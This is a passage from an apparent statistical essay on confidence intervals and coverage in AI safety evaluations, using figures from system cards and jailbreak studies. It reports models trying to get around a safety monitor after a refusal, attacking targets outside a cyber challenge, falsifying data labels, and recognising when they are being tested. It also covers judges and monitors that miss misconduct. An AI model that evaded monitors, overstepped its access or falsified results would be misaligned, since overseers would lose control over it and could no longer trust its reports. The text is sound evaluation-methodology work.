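A needlessly wide interval can also reduce safety by leading a developer to reject a better policy or run more tests on real patients. Where scores have no known limit, Bahadur and Savage's result means that the interval has to be approximate, so simulation is the best check available.

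Supporters of guaranteed intervals reply that a simulation tests only the distributions the researcher thought to include. Zhang and colleagues' interval experiments illustrate the risk. They simulated five kinds of difference between models, including no gain, a small gain and a one-sided gain, with 2,000 repetitions at each of four sample sizes. When every observed difference was zero, the Student and bootstrap intervals shrank to a single point at zero, while the Hoeffding-type and empirical Bernstein intervals kept a positive width. The measured coverage of the Student and bootstrap intervals therefore depends on how often the simulated models differ, as in the DigiWorld simulations. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the simulated coverage applies to real language models.

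Using known facts about the scores can make a guaranteed interval much narrower for the same number of samples. Identical responses get identical scores, so two models' average scores on a prompt can differ by at most 9 times the probability that their responses differ. If all 64 pairs of responses to one prompt match, the Clopper-Pearson limit on that probability is 5.6%, and the difference in average score is at most 0.50 points. Hoeffding's interval from the same 64 pairs would extend 3.1 points. Lowering the 0.50-point limit to 0.05 points would take 663 pairs, all matching.

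For pass/fail results, there is little reason to avoid a guaranteed interval. Zero failures is the case that matters most for safety, and after 500 trials without a failure, the upper limit of the two-sided interval is 0.74% for Clopper-Pearson, which is guaranteed, and 0.76% for Wilson, which is approximate, so the guarantee does not widen the interval. For graded scores between known limits, Abraham recommends the Gaffke interval, which with 30 scores was on average only 7% wider than Student's t. The older objection that guaranteed intervals are too wide applies mainly to Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein bounds.

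The disagreement remains for importance weights. An approximate interval can be hundreds of times narrower than a guaranteed one, but it relies on the sample including every form of failure that contributes much to the rate. A simulation can't check this assumption for a new model, because the researcher would have to know the missing form of failure to simulate it. An evaluator who reports the narrow interval should also report the upper bound from direct responses, which doesn't rely on that assumption.

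### What no bound repairs

The guarantees assume independence, as the approximations do. Suppose a safety test has 500 prompts built from 10 jailbreak templates, and each template either always works or never does. If 10% of all such templates work, the test finds no failures 35% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is then 0.6%, while the true failure rate is 10%. Betting intervals allow some dependence, as long as the expected score of each response is the same regardless of earlier results. Templates violate this condition too, because after one failure the next prompt from the same template is more likely to fail.

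The evaluator can restore the guarantee by treating each template as one observation. Each template's share of failures is a score between 0 and 1, so the Gaffke interval applies to the 10 shares if the templates are independent and have equally many prompts. If all 10 shares are zero, the upper bound is 26%.

A guarantee also covers only the distribution that the evaluator sampled. Dietrich and colleagues' cruise-control figure of 0.85% is for starting points spread evenly over a chosen set and for cars that brake at 3 m/s², so it isn't a collision rate for real roads. Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of prompts can matter. They computed 36 bootstrap intervals for the difference between two judge models' estimates of a gain. Thirteen intervals excluded zero when they resampled only the repeated generations for fixed prompts, five did when they resampled the prompts, and none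 did when they resampled both.

Wrong labels become more damaging as the sample grows. If 1% of responses are harmful and the judge misses 30% of those, the measured rate averages 0.7%. With 500 responses, the Clopper-Pearson interval is wide enough that it will usually still contain 1%. With 50,000, it runs from about 0.63% to 0.77% and almost never contains 1%. The interval still has its guaranteed coverage, but only for the rate at which the judge flags responses.

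## How far published safety figures can be expected to reach 95%

Nobody knows the true failure rate of a released model, so a reader has to infer the coverage of a published interval from the design of the evaluation. To do this, the reader needs to know how many test items there were, how many sources they came from, how many times each item was attempted and how the interval was calculated. Safety reports often omit some of these facts, and many of their figures have no interval.

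### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". A paper that only showed error bars could count, so the share that ran a formal test may be lower than 16%. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* drops this distinction and reports that only 16% ran any statistical tests. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, *Measuring what matters*, uses almost the same wording as Arawjo.

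The 445 papers introduced new benchmarks at six research conferences between 2018 and 2024. The figure is weak evidence about safety evaluations because only 8.1% of the papers concerned alignment, and it does not cover company reports. The papers were also hard to classify. When two reviewers independently classified a random sample of 46, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing on about 76% of the papers. The average covers 30 questions, and whether a paper reports uncertainty may be easier to judge than most of them.

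Better formulas would not correct for non-random sampling. A confidence interval meant to apply beyond the benchmark's own questions assumes that those questions are a random sample. In the same review, only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, while 12.3% used whatever data were readily available. Nearly half (47.5%) included synthetic examples to increase their size, and these form clusters if they are variants of existing questions.

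Bean and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend random or stratified sampling and advise evaluators to validate any automated processing of the answers. In their NIST report, Keller and colleagues also distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, the necessary statistical tools already exist, but developers use them unevenly and the field has no common framework.

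### What an unlabeled error bar covers

A bar of one standard error on either side of an estimate covers the true value about 68% of the time if the estimates are normally distributed and the standard error is correct. In AI evaluations, coverage can be much lower. It would be 57% for the model that passed 95% of prompts in the 20-prompt test. Coverage is 63% with five training runs with normally distributed results, and 58% with three. It is 28% for 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 10 templates, because the usual formula understates the standard error by a factor of 2.77.

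Arawjo argues that people nevertheless read these bars as almost certain to contain the truth. In one example, GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar does not overlap any other, but it does overlap once the bars show 95% intervals. When the bars of two independent results just touch, the $p$-value for the difference is about 0.16 if the bars show one standard error and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals, and readers can't tell which applies if the chart is unlabeled.

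Error bars are often unlabeled or incompletely labeled. Arawjo found that Scale AI gives a mean plus or minus an unexplained number, which its full leaderboard calls only a "range". Epoch AI identifies its bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart. Anthropic says it computed some of its bars by "bootstrap sampling within problems", but not whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what level. If the resampling never changes the set of problems, the bars also omit the uncertainty from choosing those problems. In the DigiWorld simulations, intervals computed by resampling only the attempts had 17% coverage.

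Arawjo recommends clearly labeled 95% intervals, with shading that fades out towards the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals so that readers do not treat the edge as a sharp boundary.

### Four safety results from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests of what was then the company's most capable widely released model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. The table lists three results from the system card and one from the multilingual study. Calculations for the last column that involve clusters assume an intraclass correlation of 0.1.

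| Result | Items and attempts | Clusters | Published interval | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra tried to get around a safety monitor in 0% of rollouts | probably at least 286 rollouts (inferred) | not stated | none | no interval to assess |
| Astra refused 98.3% of jailbreaks about severe violence | roughly 400 prompts (inferred) | not stated | 96.9% to 99.5%, method not stated | about 90% if prompts are independent |
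| Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples | 499 samples | not stated | none | for a Wilson interval, about 95% if samples are independent, 58% if they come from ten scenarios |
| Olmo-3.1 answered 13.7% of translated harmful requests | up to 177,000 prompts, one response each | 200 original requests | yes | about 16% if it treats prompts as independent, 91% to 95% if it resamples the original requests |

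The monitor in the first row, called Auto-review, is a second model that blocks commands it considers unsafe. Each rollout starts just after Auto-review has refused an action, and the tested model fails if it retries the action or looks for a way around the refusal. Astra never failed, whereas its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of rollouts. OpenAI does not give the number of rollouts for this result, but there were probably at least 286. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a flaw in the monitor's setup in 0.3% of cases, and with fewer than 286 rollouts, even a single case would round to 0.4% or more.

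Astra's reported failure rate is 0%. If that figure came from 300 rollouts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1.0%. The bound for similar tasks in general could be much higher. If the rollouts were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model always behaved the same way on a given task, it would be 9.5%. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the 0% as an example of how developers measure rare failures by brute-force counting. OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures in these tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction.

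The system card gives sample sizes for some of its other zeros. OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of "0.00%" for "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra, across 151 tasks with misleading hints. The two decimals suggest more precision than 151 tasks can provide. A single failure would have made the rate 0.66%, and the upper bound is 2.0%. The agents also passed all 17 cases in which a permission explicitly changed during a task, but the upper bound on the failure rate for such cases is 16%.

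The choice of unit matters even more in a test of malicious emails. In each of 100 rollouts, an agent received 166 attack emails among ordinary ones, and no attack succeeded. If all 16,600 attack emails were independent trials, the upper bound would be 0.018% per email. But emails in the same rollout may not be independent, since an agent that notices one attack might become more suspicious of the next. With the rollout as the unit, the upper bound is 3.0% per rollout. Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested, which an automated attacker wrote.

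The jailbreak results in the second row do have 95% intervals. Those for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the system card later, match a Wilson interval for 400 prompts with a continuity correction, which widens the interval slightly to allow for whole-number counts. Astra's intervals do not fit this method. For its refusal rate of 98.3%, the same formula would give 96.3% to 99.2%, but the published interval is 96.9% to 99.5%, which is close to what the Wald formula or the percentile bootstrap would give. If the true refusal rate is 98.3% and the 400 prompts are independent, the Wald interval covers the true rate about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval without the correction.

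Attacker models wrote these jailbreak prompts. Half came from an attacker that generated none of Astra's training data, which makes the test more informative about new attacks. But prompts from the same attacker probably share tactics, so if the evaluation used only a few attackers, its interval may have much lower coverage for attackers in general.

For the third result, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples, for example by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 samples. Assuming the samples are independent, the Wilson intervals are 9.5% to 15.2% and 0.1% to 1.4%. If they came from ten scenarios with 50 samples each, an intraclass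 correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of 5.9. Even then, the drop from 12% to 0.4% would be more than three standard errors.

Apollo Research used the opposite design, running one simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of the runs, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. Only the model's responses vary between runs, so this interval should reach its stated coverage for that task, but not for research tasks in general. Apollo Research warns that its low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested.

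The multilingual study has the clearest cluster structure. Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, replaced the harmful terms with placeholders, translated the templates and filled them in again. This produced up to 15 variants of each request per language. Olmo-3.1, an open model, answered none of the original English requests but 13.7% of the translated ones. An interval that treated every prompt as independent would extend about 0.16 percentage points either way. If variants of the same request had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the interval should extend 1.5 points either way.

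The variants differ considerably in their effect. On a second set of requests, testing only one way of filling in each template would have missed roughly half of the templates that produced an unsafe answer. The true intraclass correlation may therefore be low, but with almost 900 variants per request, even a value of 0.01 would reduce coverage to 47%. Resampling whole requests avoids this problem, as METR does with task families in its time-horizon intervals. The finding that Olmo-3.1 is less safe in translation holds with either method, because it had no failures on 200 English requests, which gives an upper limit of 1.8% for its English failure rate.

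### Errors outside the interval

Sampling intervals don't account for mistakes in the evaluation itself. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly. OpenAI also made slight updates to several alignment tests, after which the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review rose from 5% to 7.3%. Some of that increase may be chance, but an interval from the first version would not include the effect of changing the test.

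Automated judges are a larger source of error because they affect so many safety results. Suppose a judge catches a share $c$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses. If the model's true failure rate is $p$, the expected flag rate $q$ and the corrected failure rate are

$$q = cp + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{c-f}$$

If the judge flags 1% of responses, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, the true failure rate is 0.63%. If it instead wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the true failure rate is zero. An evaluator who checks the judge on 200 harmless responses and finds no mistakes can rule out only false-flag rates above 1.5%, so in this example every flag could still be wrong.

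The results of OpenAI's simulated deployment of Astra depend heavily on the accuracy of an automated monitor. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 30% to 69%. But if the monitor wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless tasks, about 16 of Astra's 34 flags would be mistakes. To show that the false-flag rate is below 0.03%, OpenAI would need to check about 10,000 harmless tasks without finding a wrong flag.

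False flags that are equally common for both models would make the improvement look smaller than it is. Missed failures could make it look larger, because the monitor judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra's serious failures was less than 47% of its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol's, Astra misbehaved more often. A gap that large may be unlikely, because in OpenAI's sabotage tests a specialized monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning missed almost nothing.

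Reviewing only the samples that the judge flagged can remove false positives but can't find failures the judge missed, so it can lower a failure rate but never raise it. In each of two tests of Astra with a simulated four-hour time budget, the judge flagged one sample. OpenAI reclassified both as false positives after manual review.

The labels on the test prompts can also be wrong. Human raters in the multilingual study agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. GPT-OSS-20B, another open model, refused 31.8% of the supposedly benign HarmBench prompts. In the extreme case, a human would consider all of those refused prompts harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may overstate unnecessary refusals. They also had two judges from another model family check 5,000 responses, and this check confirmed the direction of the main results but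 not the exact rates.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines many automated judgments with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The judge labels a large set of $N$ responses.
2. Humans and the judge both label another $n$ responses, drawn at random.
3. The evaluator adds the average difference between the human and automated labels in the second set to the judge's flag rate in the first.

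With $J$ for the judge's label and $Y$ for the human one, the estimate and its variance for independent responses are

$$\hat p = \bar J_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-J_i), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-J)}{n}$$

Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 responses. In a separate sample of 500, humans find 20 failures, and the judge flags 13 of them plus 2 harmless responses. The judge's rate in this sample is 3% and the human rate is 4%, so the correction adds 1 point and raises the estimate to 4%. The corrected interval is 2.8% to 5.2%. The 500 human labels alone would give 2.3% to 5.7%, and the judge alone would give 2.7% to 3.3%, which excludes the corrected estimate. A refined version of the method, PPI++, gives the judge less weight if its labels predict the human labels poorly.

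The variance formula assumes independent responses, so it fails for clustered data. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured the effect on Japanese television news, not on safety evaluations. They estimated the share of video frames that showed the prime minister, using a face-recognition system as the judge. All 67,062 frames, from 2,266 broadcasts, had human labels, so they knew the true share was 10.9%. They then drew broadcasts at random, revealed some of the human labels and computed a 95% interval, repeating this 2,500 times for each setting.

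Intervals that treated frames as independent covered the true share only 25% to 54% of the time. Cluster-robust intervals, which work like Miller's clustered standard error, covered it 93% to 95% of the time in every setting but one. Their coverage was 88% when humans had labeled only about 5% of the broadcasts, or roughly 113. Intervals from the face-recognition system alone covered the true share about 20% of the time, even after a correction for clustering, because the system missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances.

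The intraclass correlation was 0.71 for the human labels and 0.50 for the system's errors, so the exact coverage figures do not carry over to safety tests with weaker clustering. But responses to the same jailbreak template could mislead a judge in the same way, which would create the same problem. Broska and Howes also found that, with 5% of frames labeled, labeling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading the labels across all broadcasts. A safety evaluator with a limited budget for human review would probably do better to check a few responses from every template than all responses from a few templates.

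The human labels also have to come from responses chosen without regard to the judge's verdict. OpenAI's manual review covered flagged samples, so it cannot provide the correction. Even labels on randomly chosen responses give little information about very rare failures. If humans read 500 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no failures, up to 0.6% of unflagged responses could still be failures, almost ten times the rate at which the monitor flagged serious misbehavior by Astra in the simulated deployment.
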